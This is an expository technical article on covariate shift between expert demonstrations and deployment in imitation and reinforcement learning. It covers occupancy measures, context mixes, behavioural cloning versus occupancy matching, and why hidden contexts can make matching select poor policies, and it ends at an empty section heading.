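# Covariate shift between expert data and deployment in reinforcement learning

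## Expert data, contexts and occupancy measures

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of an expert. Covariate shift is a mismatch between the situations in those recordings and the situations the policy meets in use. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of such a mismatch, in which recordings from one mix of patients were used to help train a robot to dress a different mix. The robot did not learn to do the task well when its training did not correct for the difference.

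A mismatch between expert data and deployment can change which policy is best, or it can leave the best policy the same but make it harder to learn. In the worst cases, a learner trained on the data ends up with a bad policy, and more data of the same kind do not help. The main tool for telling these cases apart is the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and what it does there.

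### Policies, values and contexts

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For the dressing robot, a state might contain the positions of the sleeve and the patient's arm, and an action might be a set of joint movements.

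A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead carries the weight γ^t. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

v(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one, so rewards between 0 and 1 give a value between 0 and 1. Tennenholtz and colleagues include this factor, but Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, so their formula for the value has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ).

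A context x is a feature of the situation, such as the patient, user or road, that the environment draws at the start of an episode and keeps fixed until the end. The contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), assigns each context its own decision process. These processes share states and actions but may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and distributions of starting states. The policy may also depend on the context, written π(a | s, x), and its value is an average over the contexts in which it is run. *NASimJax* (2026), a framework for training agents that test computer networks for weaknesses, still uses essentially this definition.

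A context may affect the rewards, the dynamics or both. In the dressing task, a patient's preference for a light touch changes the reward for a given movement, while a tremor changes the dynamics of the arm.

Expert data are recorded trajectories (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ...), usually without rewards, from an expert with policy π_E. The contexts in which the expert acted follow a distribution ρ_e, called the data mix. The contexts in which the learned policy acts follow a distribution ρ_o, called the deployment mix. Context shift means that ρ_e and ρ_o differ.

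In the deployment mix of simulated patients, 20% had a tremor, 30% had muscle weakness, 40% had limited movement and 10% had no impairment. In one of the shifted mixes that Tennenholtz and colleagues used for the expert data, 70% had a tremor and 10% were in each of the other groups. The share of men rose from 30% to 80%, and the patients were heavier on average. Each recorded patient came from the shifted mix with probability β and otherwise from the deployment mix, so a higher β meant a stronger shift. At the two values they compared, 0.3 and 0.8, this shift would result in 35% and 60% of recorded patients having a tremor.

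The support condition holds if every context that can occur at deployment also occurs in the expert data. It holds for the impairments above because all four groups appear in both mixes. The density ratio ρ_o(x)/ρ_e(x) is how many times as often context x occurs at deployment as in the expert data. For tremor, with the fully shifted mix, it is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the support condition fails, the ratio is not finite for some contexts, and no amount of expert data will contain the expert's behaviour in them.

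The learner may also lack information that the expert had. A hidden context is information the expert used that is missing from the data, from the learner's observations at deployment, or from both. The distinction between these cases is important. The dressing robot, for example, could observe each patient's characteristics at deployment, but they were missing from the recordings.

### Three causes of covariate shift

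Statisticians call the inputs to a prediction covariates. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the rule from input to output stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons.

In imitation learning, the input is the situation and the output is the expert's action. Covariate shift then means that the frequencies of situations change, while the expert would still act as before in each one. Researchers use the term for at least three mismatches with different causes.

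Context shift comes from outside the learner, so even a learner that copied the expert perfectly would face it. The hospital that uses the robot serves a different population from the hospital that made the recordings.

Policy-induced shift comes from the learner's own actions. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a learned policy deviates slightly from the expert, perhaps because it had little training data or its sensors are noisy, and so reaches states the expert rarely visited. With little expert data for those states, it deviates further, and errors can accumulate over an episode. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the problem to feedback, meaning that the policy's actions affect its later inputs. An image classifier has no such feedback, because mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change the next picture it receives.

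Sampling shift comes from how the data are recorded. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider data in which every recorded action is the one the expert would take, but states appear more or less often than the expert visits them. In their example, cameras or sensors record at a different rate in each room of a four-room grid. The data therefore contain too much of one room and too little of another, although the expert's route and the environment have not changed.

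All three can be present at once, and because they share a name, it is easy to apply a remedy to the wrong one. For example, recording every room at the same rate does not keep a learner from drifting off the expert's path.

The harm a shift does also depends on what the learner can represent. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a guide for biomedical prediction, restates the classical result that ordinary training still leads to optimal predictions under covariate shift if the model is flexible enough to contain the true rule and there is enough data. A model that is too constrained may fit well only in some regions of the input space, in which case it helps to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the target population. The corresponding property in imitation is realizability. An expert is realizable if some policy available to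 the learner reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. An expert who relies on something the learner cannot observe is generally not realizable, however large the learner's neural network is.

### The occupancy measure

For a policy π in a fixed context x, the occupancy measure is

d_π(s,a | x) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a | x, π),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and all the weights together sum to one. There is another way to read the formula. Suppose that after every step the episode ends with probability 1 − γ. Then d_π(s,a | x) is the probability that the last thing the agent does is to take action a in state s.

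Averaging over a mix ρ gives the context-averaged occupancy:

d_π(s,a; ρ) = Σ_x ρ(x) · d_π(s,a | x)

If the data do not include contexts, even unlimited recordings of the expert would give only this average, d_πE(s,a; ρ_e), taken over the mix of contexts in which the data were collected.

Zhu and colleagues describe the occupancy measure as a policy's statistical "footprint". Not every distribution over states and actions can be one, because an agent has to get to a state before it can spend time there. Within one context, with ν(s) for the probability of starting in s, the total in each state must satisfy

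Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ)·ν(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) · d(s′,a′).

In this equation, called the flow constraint, the first term on the right is the share that starts in s, and the second is the share that arrives from elsewhere. Expert data with sampling shift may not satisfy the constraint. For example, a camera that runs twice as fast in one room records visit frequencies that no route through the building would produce.

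An occupancy measure also determines the policy that produced it, at least in the states that policy visits. Dividing d(s,a) by the sum of d over all actions in state s gives π(a | s). *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on this one-to-one correspondence, which holds for a single decision process. It also holds with multiple contexts if the state includes the context. It can fail for the context-averaged occupancy, because different combinations of behaviour across contexts can have the same average.

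The main reason to work with occupancies is that value is linear in them. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the probability of being there at that time. Adding up the time steps with their discount weights turns those probabilities into the occupancy measure, so that

v(π) = Σ_x ρ_o(x) · Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a | x) · r(s,a,x).

If the reward depends only on state and action, it can move outside the average over contexts, which leaves

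v(π) = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) · d_π(s,a; ρ_o).

A useful bound follows. Take two policies with averaged occupancies d_1 and d_2, and rewards between 0 and 1. Their values differ by the sum of r(s,a) · (d_1(s,a) − d_2(s,a)). Since no reward is negative, dropping every pair where d_1 is smaller than d_2 cannot lower the sum. Since no reward exceeds 1, replacing the remaining rewards by 1 cannot lower it either. What is left is the total variation distance between the two occupancies, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The same argument works with the policies swapped, so

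|v(π_1) − v(π_2)| ≤ ½ · Σ_{s,a} |d_1(s,a) − d_2(s,a)|.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the bound in this way. It defines values without the factor 1 − γ and allows rewards up to r_max, which multiplies the right-hand side by r_max/(1 − γ). *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a bound of this type as the last step in an argument that starts with how differently the learner and the expert act in each state.

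The bound explains why matching an expert's occupancy is appealing. A learner whose occupancy is close to the expert's will earn nearly as much reward as the expert, whatever the reward function is, and can do so without knowing that function. But the argument requires a reward that doesn't depend on the context. If the same state and action can be good for one patient and bad for another, occupancies averaged over patients no longer determine a policy's value.

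### What cloning and matching fit

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. As Santana describes it, the method breaks the expert's trajectories into separate state-action pairs, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's. For a choice among a few options, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average loss over the data.

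Behavioral cloning fits the conditional distribution of actions given states. How often a state appears in the data affects only how much errors there count. If the policy can reproduce the expert exactly and the data are plentiful, these weights stop mattering in states the data cover. With less data or a simpler policy, the learner gives up accuracy in rare states to gain it in common ones. Cloning is a form of offline imitation because it learns only from the expert's recorded trajectories, without access to the environment.

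Occupancy matching seeks a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from states without actions, divides these methods into adversarial methods and those based on density ratios. According to the survey, matching only the states an expert visits does not generally ensure similar behaviour. When the data include actions, methods usually match states and actions together.

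The best-known adversarial method is Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator D, a classifier that receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Update D to separate the learner's states and actions from the expert's.
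3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D(s,a) as the cost, so that it moves towards behaviour that D attributes to the expert.

For a fixed policy π, the best possible discriminator outputs d_π/(d_π + d_E), where d_π and d_E are the occupancies of the policy and the expert. It outputs one half everywhere exactly when the two occupancies are equal. Ho and Ermon show that, apart from a term that rewards randomness in the policy, the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancies, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are equal.

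Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the expert as 1. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7, even with few expert trajectories. Cloning never scored above 0.6 on the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, but it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from rewards had taken. They trained the experts and the learners in the same environments, so these results concern scarce data and policy-induced shift, not a change of contexts.

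GAIL has to run the policy again after every update. It is an example of on-policy imitation, which learns on states that the learner itself reaches. The DICE family avoids this by estimating a density ratio between occupancies. According to *OLLIE* (2024), the name goes back to work from 2019 on evaluating a policy from another policy's data. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) gives the ratio in that early method, DualDICE, as

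w(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / d_D(s,a),

where d_D is the distribution of states and actions in the data. The difficulty is that d_π seems to require running π. A substitution gets around it. Take any function u of state and action, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and the action that π takes there. The average of u(s,a) − γ·u(s′,a′) under d_π equals 1 − γ times the average of u at the first step of an episode, because every later term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. An average over everything the policy would go on to do has become an average over starting states, and the data can supply those.

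*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) rewrites the distribution-matching objective so that it no longer needs data from the current policy. Its algorithm, ValueDICE, learns the policy directly from that objective, without an explicit reward or a separate reinforcement learning stage.

A change in state frequencies changes the weights on the errors in cloning, but it changes the target itself in matching. If GAIL runs in the deployment environment, it compares the learner's occupancy under ρ_o with the expert's under ρ_e, so even the expert's own policy would generally fail to match. Sampling shift causes a similar problem. Seo and colleagues argue that cloning is the more natural starting point there, because the recorded actions are right even though the recorded frequencies are wrong, whereas matching trains the learner to reproduce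 the wrong frequencies. They expect both to fail if the shift is severe.

### A three-state example

In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, every episode starts in state A. Action a_B leads to state B and action a_C leads to state C, and the agent then stays in that state for good. There are two contexts, x1 and x2. In x1 the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in B, and in x2 it earns 1 for each step in C. All other rewards are zero. The context affects the reward but not the dynamics.

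The expert knows the context and takes a_B in x1 and a_C in x2. Its actions make no difference once it reaches a final state, so we assume it repeats a_B in B and a_C in C.

Let γ be 0.9. The first step, in A, has weight 0.1, and all later steps together have weight 0.9. In x1 the expert's occupancy is therefore 0.1 for taking a_B in A and 0.9 for B. In x2 it is 0.1 for taking a_C in A and 0.9 for C. If 70% of the data come from x1, the averaged occupancy of B is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

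| State and action | 70% of episodes in x1 | 30% of episodes in x1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, a_B | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| A, a_C | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| B, a_B | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| C, a_C | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The expert follows the same policy in both columns and has a value of 0.9 in both, since it misses only the first step's reward. Yet the total variation distance between the columns is 0.4. If the reward did not depend on the context, the two values could differ by that full amount. For example, if a_B in A and every step in B always gave a reward of 1, and nothing else gave any reward, the same behaviour would have a value of 0.7 under the first mix and 0.3 under the second.

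In the example, the change of mix fits the statistical definition of covariate shift if the data include the context, because the expert's rule is then the same in both columns and only the frequency of x1 changes. If the data omit the context, the rule appears to change too, because in state A the expert takes a_B 70% of the time under the first mix and 30% under the second. Under the second mix, a policy that always does the opposite of the expert would produce exactly the first column, so matching the expert's occupancy can select the worst policy available.

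## When a different mix of contexts changes the optimal policy

Suppose a learner knows the rewards and has unlimited data, so it can find a policy with the highest possible value under the data mix ρ_e. The shift changes the optimal policy if that policy is not also optimal under the deployment mix ρ_o. These assumptions leave out most of what makes learning hard in practice, including the lack of rewards in expert data.

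Whether a different mix of contexts changes the optimal policy depends mainly on whether the policy's behaviour can be set separately in each context. If it can, and the data cover every context, the mix doesn't matter. If behaviour in one context constrains behaviour in another, gaining value in some contexts means losing it in others, and the best compromise depends on how common each context is.

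### A policy that sees the context

Write v_x(π) for the value of policy π in context x alone. Its value under a mix ρ is then

v_ρ(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) · v_x(π).

A policy that observes the context and can follow a different rule in each one can maximise every term of this sum separately. For example, changing how the dressing robot handles patients with a tremor does not affect the policy's value for patients with muscle weakness.

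Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, under the support condition, every policy that is optimal for ρ_e is also optimal for ρ_o. The argument has four steps:

1. Let π be optimal under ρ_e, and suppose that it is not optimal in some context z that occurs in the data.
2. Build a second policy that copies π in every other context and acts optimally in z.
3. Under ρ_e, the second policy's value is higher than that of π by ρ_e(z) times the improvement in z. This contradicts the optimality of π, so π must be optimal in every context in the data.
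4. By the support condition, those contexts include every context that can occur at deployment. So π maximises every term of the sum that has a positive weight under ρ_o, and no policy can have a higher value there.

A policy that is optimal at deployment may not be optimal under the data mix. For example, if the data include patients whom the hospital will never see, a policy can treat those patients badly and still be optimal at deployment.

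In the three-state example, the expert's policy is therefore optimal whatever the share of episodes in x1.

The result holds only if the policy is exactly optimal. Suppose a policy acts perfectly in a context that makes up 99% of the data, but earns 0 instead of 1 in the remaining 1%. Its average return under the data mix is only 0.01 below the optimum, a gap that a learner with limited data might not detect. If the rare context makes up half of deployment, the gap is 0.5.

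### Contexts that never occur in the data

If ρ_e(x) is zero, how a policy acts in x does not affect its value under the data mix. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore assume the support condition in their analysis of context shift.

When deployment includes contexts missing from the expert data, a best policy still exists, but the data do not determine it. Suppose that no recorded patient had a tremor, 20% of patients at deployment do, and the reward for each patient lies between 0 and 1. Two policies that take the same action for every recorded patient can differ in value by up to 0.2 at deployment, and more recordings from the same mix cannot show which is better.

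A neural network will still extrapolate from other patients to choose an action for a patient with a tremor. That may work well, but only if the patients are alike in the ways that matter, which the data cannot confirm. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) gives the agent a short recording of exploration in the new context, from which the agent infers what has changed. Even this method requires the states and actions that start a test episode to lie within the support of the training data.

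### A policy that cannot see the context

If the policy does not observe the context, it must use the same rule π(a | s) in every context. The best rule maximises the average return over contexts, with each context weighted by its share of the mix.

Suppose a one-step task has two contexts, x1 and x2. Action a gives a reward of 1 in x1 and 0 in x2, action b does the reverse, and action c gives 0.6 in both.

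| Action | Pays in x1 | Pays in x2 | Average at 70% x1 | Average at 50% x1 | Average at 30% x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If x1 has probability p, the average rewards are p for a, 1 − p for b and 0.6 for c. So a is best when p is above 0.6, b is best when p is below 0.4, and c is best in between. A learner trained at p = 0.7 will choose a. If p is 0.3 at deployment, it will earn 0.3 on average, although b would earn 0.7. A policy that could condition on the context would earn 1 at every value of p.

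Action c is not the best choice in either context. It is worth taking only because the agent doesn't know which context it is in. Choosing at random between a and b is no substitute for c, since at p = 0.5 any mix of the two earns 0.5.

In a longer episode, the agent may be able to work out the context from what happens. Suppose it makes the choice N ≥ 2 times in the same context and sees each reward. It can try a once, then keep playing a if it gives a reward and switch to b if it doesn't. This earns p + N − 1 in total. With p = 0.5 and N = 2 that is 1.5, while playing c twice earns 1.2. The mix now matters only for which action to try first. At a deployment mix of 0.3, an agent that starts with a instead of b loses 0.4 over the whole episode, however long it is. An agent that always plays a loses 0.4 at every step compared with one that always plays b.

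Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give a general condition. They study training curricula that deliberately show an agent some environments more often than it will meet them in use. Let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far. The value of continuing with policy π is then proportional to

Σ_x ρ_o(x) · P(τ | x) · V(π | τ, x),

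where P(τ | x) is the probability of that history in context x, and V is the value of continuing from there if the context is x. If only one context could have produced τ, only one term is left, and its weight has no effect on which policy is best. Replacing ρ_o with ρ_e then makes no difference, as long as ρ_e also gives that context some probability. So when the two mixes cover the same contexts, a shift can change the best way to continue only if the history leaves the context uncertain. Even then it may not. In the payoff table, a remains the best action when p rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

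Jiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. If the training curriculum includes a lot of ice, the car learns to drive slowly even in fair weather. Training on the deployment mix would avoid this but give the car little practice on ice. Their method, SAMPLR, keeps the curriculum's training roads but changes what the policy learns from them. At each step, it samples a state that is plausible given the history and the deployment mix, simulates the next step from there, and trains on the result. They prove that a policy optimal for this objective is also optimal under the deployment mix, for all histories that occur in training. The method requires knowledge of the deployment mix and a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

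The mix of contexts also matters for imitation without rewards. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a learner that cannot see part of what the expert sees. They propose that in each state the learner should take the action the expert would choose most often across the population. If the expert's rule stays the same, this target can differ between sites only when the distribution of the unseen variable differs. In the payoff table, an expert who sees the context plays a in x1 and b in x2, so the target is a when p is above 0.5 and b when it is below. The target is never c, even at the mixes where c earns the most, because it is chosen to match the better-informed expert rather than to maximize reward.

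### A policy too simple to treat contexts separately

A policy may observe the context and still be unable to respond correctly to every context because its form is too restrictive. A policy that ignores the context is the extreme case, but milder restrictions have the same kind of effect.

Suppose that a car should start braking 1 unit before a junction on a slow road, and 4 units before it on a road where it travels twice as fast. The policy can only choose a distance proportional to speed: k on the slow road and 2k on the fast one. No value of k is right for both. If training minimises the average squared error, the best k depends on the mix:

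| Share of slow roads | Best k | Distance on slow road (correct: 1) | Distance on fast road (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.94 | 1.94 | 3.88 |

The policy trained on each mix has its larger error on the rarer road. If the data come from the first mix and the car drives in the second, the first row's policy has an average squared error of 0.85 at deployment, compared with 0.19 for the second row's policy. Weighting the training examples fixes this. Slow roads are a quarter as common at deployment as in the data, and fast roads are four times as common, so their weights are 0.25 and 4. Training on the original data with these weights gives k = 1.94. A policy that could also use the square of the speed would be right on both roads without weights.

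Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, for such a model and a large sample, the best weight for each observation is the density ratio of its inputs, as in the braking example. If the model is correctly specified, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights all observations equally, is optimal. With a moderate sample, the best weights for a misspecified model lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

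The reason is much the same as in the proof for policies that see the context. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains that the true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood at every input. Any other parameters fall short by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. Parameters that are best at every input are also best for any average over inputs, so changing how common the inputs are cannot make other parameters better.

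The mix still affects how fast a correctly specified model learns. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, with n observations, the extra error at deployment shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the data and deployment distributions. They measure how much an observation from each distribution reveals about the parameters. Suppose, in the braking example, that the correct distance really were proportional to speed, and that the recordings had some random noise. With the speeds coded as 1 and 2, the information would be proportional to the average squared speed, which is 1.6 in the data and 3.4 at deployment. The bound would then be about twice as large as for the same number of observations from the deployment mix. The paper also proves that, up to a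 constant factor, no other method can do better across such problems.

It is less clear how this applies to large neural networks, which can represent very complicated rules but may still not include the right one. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that earlier work had not systematically studied highly flexible models that are misspecified in this way.

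### What counts as a change in the optimal policy

Whether a covariate shift changes the optimal policy depends on which policies are available. In the payoff table, lowering the share of x1 from 70% to 30% changes the best action for a policy that can't see the context, but doesn't change the best policy among those that can see it.

The optimal policy and its value can also change independently. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.7, the value of a falls by 0.25, but a is still the best action and retraining would not recover the loss. If p falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the highest value available without seeing the context stays at 0.7, but a different action achieves it. A drop in performance after deployment therefore does not by itself show that a better policy exists.

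Imitation may fail to find the optimal policy even when the change in contexts leaves that policy the same, as the three-state example showed for recordings that omit the context. The proof for policies that see the context concerns maximising a known reward, so it doesn't show that imitation will succeed.

### When training covers only some contexts

In the cases so far, a policy that observed the context could also learn what to do in it. When the number of training contexts is limited, an agent may fully observe a new context and still not know what to do in it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this uncertainty can change the best policy even when the new contexts come from the same mix as the training contexts.

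In one example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map is optimal in all of them. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, although that was not the best strategy in any training zoo.

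Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. The agent starts with a prior distribution over possible environments and updates it on the training data 𝒟, which gives a posterior P(M | 𝒟). Each episode draws an environment M from the posterior and keeps it fixed, and the agent sees the states of M but not which environment it is. If the true environment really does come from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time is

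E over M from P(M | 𝒟) of J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the return of π in environment M. This has the same form as the average in the payoff table, with the agent's beliefs in place of the mix. It also offers a way to choose an action in contexts that the data don't cover, although the choice then depends on the prior.

Looking through the windows corresponds to action c. Ghosh and colleagues also construct a case with two equally likely environments. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and staying put gives 0 in both. Staying put is suboptimal in each environment, but it is the best choice for an agent that has no memory and doesn't know which environment it is in. They prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the plausible environments and still do worse than acting at random, if its losses in the others are large enough.

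An agent with memory can often do better than hedge. In another of their tasks, the agent guesses the label of an image of clothing and loses one point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has made 20 guesses. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy that repeated its first guess even when that guess was wrong. Suppose one label has probability 0.8 and another 0.2. An agent that repeats the likelier label loses 4 points on average, because all 20 guesses are wrong one time in five. An agent that tries the likelier label first and the other second loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory does best by choosing labels at random, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. In this example, it chooses the likelier label two-thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 points on average.

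Computing the posterior is rarely feasible, so a practical method called LEEP draws several overlapping samples of the training contexts and trains a policy on each, with a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP scored higher than a standard method on unseen levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. The paper describes LEEP as a crude approximation because it represents the posterior with only a few samples.

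Later work builds on the idea that a policy should account for what it will learn after deployment. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that solve mathematical problems. In the paper's simplest example, four answers are equally likely to be correct. A policy that cannot adapt to feedback reaches the correct answer with probability 1/4, while one that rules out each wrong answer after trying it always reaches the correct one.

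In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that learning from recorded data should produce policies that remember, explore and correct themselves. They discuss the main objection, that value estimates are often much too high for actions missing from the data. Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which is also the cautious choice when mistakes could do serious harm. Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may be necessary, but argue that too much removes actions that could later prove useful. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tries to avoid explicit penalties of this kind by training the policy in long simulated episodes. How much an adaptive policy gains depends on whether it can try things without doing serious harm. Wrong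 guesses about a clothing label do little harm, but a robot dressing a patient may have good reason to choose the equivalent of c.

The experts can also demonstrate exploration. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025) hid part of the task from human experts but kept the full observations in the recordings. In one experiment, people steered a robot arm to insert pegs into holes, with the shape of the hole masked on their screens. They had to explore to get the peg in, and the policy cloned from them learned to do the same. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, a policy cloned from fully informed experts succeeded in 20% of attempts on a plus-shaped peg and 17% on an ellipse. The policy cloned from experts who couldn't see the hole's shape succeeded in 100% and 96%.

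Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the cloned policy falls short of the best policy for each task. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I measures how much the expert knows about which task it is. Hiding information from the expert reduces this term but can increase another term, which counts how often the expert's actions differ from the best ones. In a version of the peg experiment that added random noise to the experts' images, a moderate amount of noise helped the policy on new shapes. With the most noise, the experts themselves succeeded only 58% of the time, and the policy's success on the plus-shaped peg fell back to 21%.

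## Contexts missing from the data: how matching the expert can select the worst policy

Recordings of an expert often leave out something the expert knew. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute this to privacy rules, incomplete recording, and features that are continually added to working systems and so are missing from older logs. The learner may still observe the missing information when it acts, as the dressing robot did.

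In this setting, the context x is hidden only in the expert data. The expert knew x and acted optimally, but the recordings contain only states and actions. The learner sees x at deployment and can practise in the deployment environment, so it can learn how common each context is and how actions change the state in each one, but it receives no rewards. It has to use the recordings to find a policy π(a | s, x) that depends on the context.

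The data therefore reveal only the context-averaged occupancy d_πE(s,a; ρ_e). *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a planner whose data omit the context cannot recover the expert's rule or the dynamics for each context. The learner here gets the dynamics from practice but still lacks the expert's rule.

### The ambiguity set

One approach is to look for a policy whose averaged occupancy at deployment equals the one in the data. Tennenholtz and colleagues define the ambiguity set as all the deterministic policies that do this:

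Υ = { deterministic π : d_π(s,a; ρ_o) = d_πE(s,a; ρ_e) for every s and a }.

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state and context. When the learner sees the context, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so considering only deterministic policies doesn't lower the best attainable reward.

With only one context, the occupancy measure would determine the policy in every state the policy visits. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) also proves this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With several contexts, the data still provide only one number for each state and action, but the learner must choose one for each state, action and context, so ten contexts require ten times as many numbers as the data provide.

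Inferring a reward function from the data and then training on it does not avoid the problem. Ho and Ermon show that this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is the dual of occupancy matching, so the policy trained on the inferred reward ends up with the expert's occupancy. If the recordings contain only states and actions, the policy's occupancy again matches the expert's on average over contexts.

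### When the two mixes are the same

Suppose first that ρ_e = ρ_o. A deterministic expert then belongs to the ambiguity set. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a learner who knows nothing about the reward cannot rule out any other member either. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any member π_0. Its averaged occupancy equals the expert's, so if π_0 had been the expert, the learner would have ended up with exactly the same set.
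2. Define a reward r_0 that pays 1 whenever the agent takes the action π_0 would take in that state and context, and 0 otherwise.
3. Under r_0, π_0 earns 1 at every step, which is the most possible. A policy that acts differently in any state it reaches earns less.
4. So π_0 is optimal for r_0 and the expert is not, unless the two differ only in states that they never reach. Nothing in the data excludes r_0.

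The reward r_0 is artificial because the agent receives it for copying one particular policy. In practice, a designer usually knows something about the task. A designer who knows that patients with a tremor need slow movements, for example, can discard every member of the set that moves fastest for those patients. The theorem applies to a learner without such knowledge.

A learner who can't choose between the members can still hedge. At the start of each episode it picks one at random, with equal probabilities, and follows it to the end. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the expected value of doing so is at least

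α · v* + (1 − α) · v_min,

where v* is the optimal value, v_min is the lowest value of any member and α is the fraction of members that are optimal. This follows because the expected value is the plain average of the members' values. The optimal members contribute v* each, and the others contribute at least v_min.

There is also a single policy with the same value. In each state and context, it takes each action in proportion to the members' total occupancy for that action there. This differs from averaging the members' action probabilities, because a member that rarely reaches a state has little influence on the combined policy there.

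The guarantee can be weak. Suppose a one-step task has three equally common contexts and three actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 in a different context and 0 in the others. The expert always takes the rewarded action, so each action makes up a third of the data. Six deterministic policies match these proportions, one for each way of pairing actions with contexts. One of them has an average reward of 1, three have 1/3 and two have 0. The formula guarantees an average reward of 1/6 for hedging over these six policies, and the true average is 1/3. Choosing actions uniformly at random also gives 1/3, so hedging gains nothing from the data in this case.

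Finding the set can be difficult too. In each round, the algorithm that Tennenholtz and colleagues propose searches for a deterministic policy that is close to the recorded occupancy but far from the policies it has already found. It stops when it finds the same policy again. They prove that, if the two aims are suitably balanced, it needs one round for each policy in the set. The example above would need 3,628,800 rounds with ten equally common contexts and ten actions.

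### Opposite policies that produce the same data

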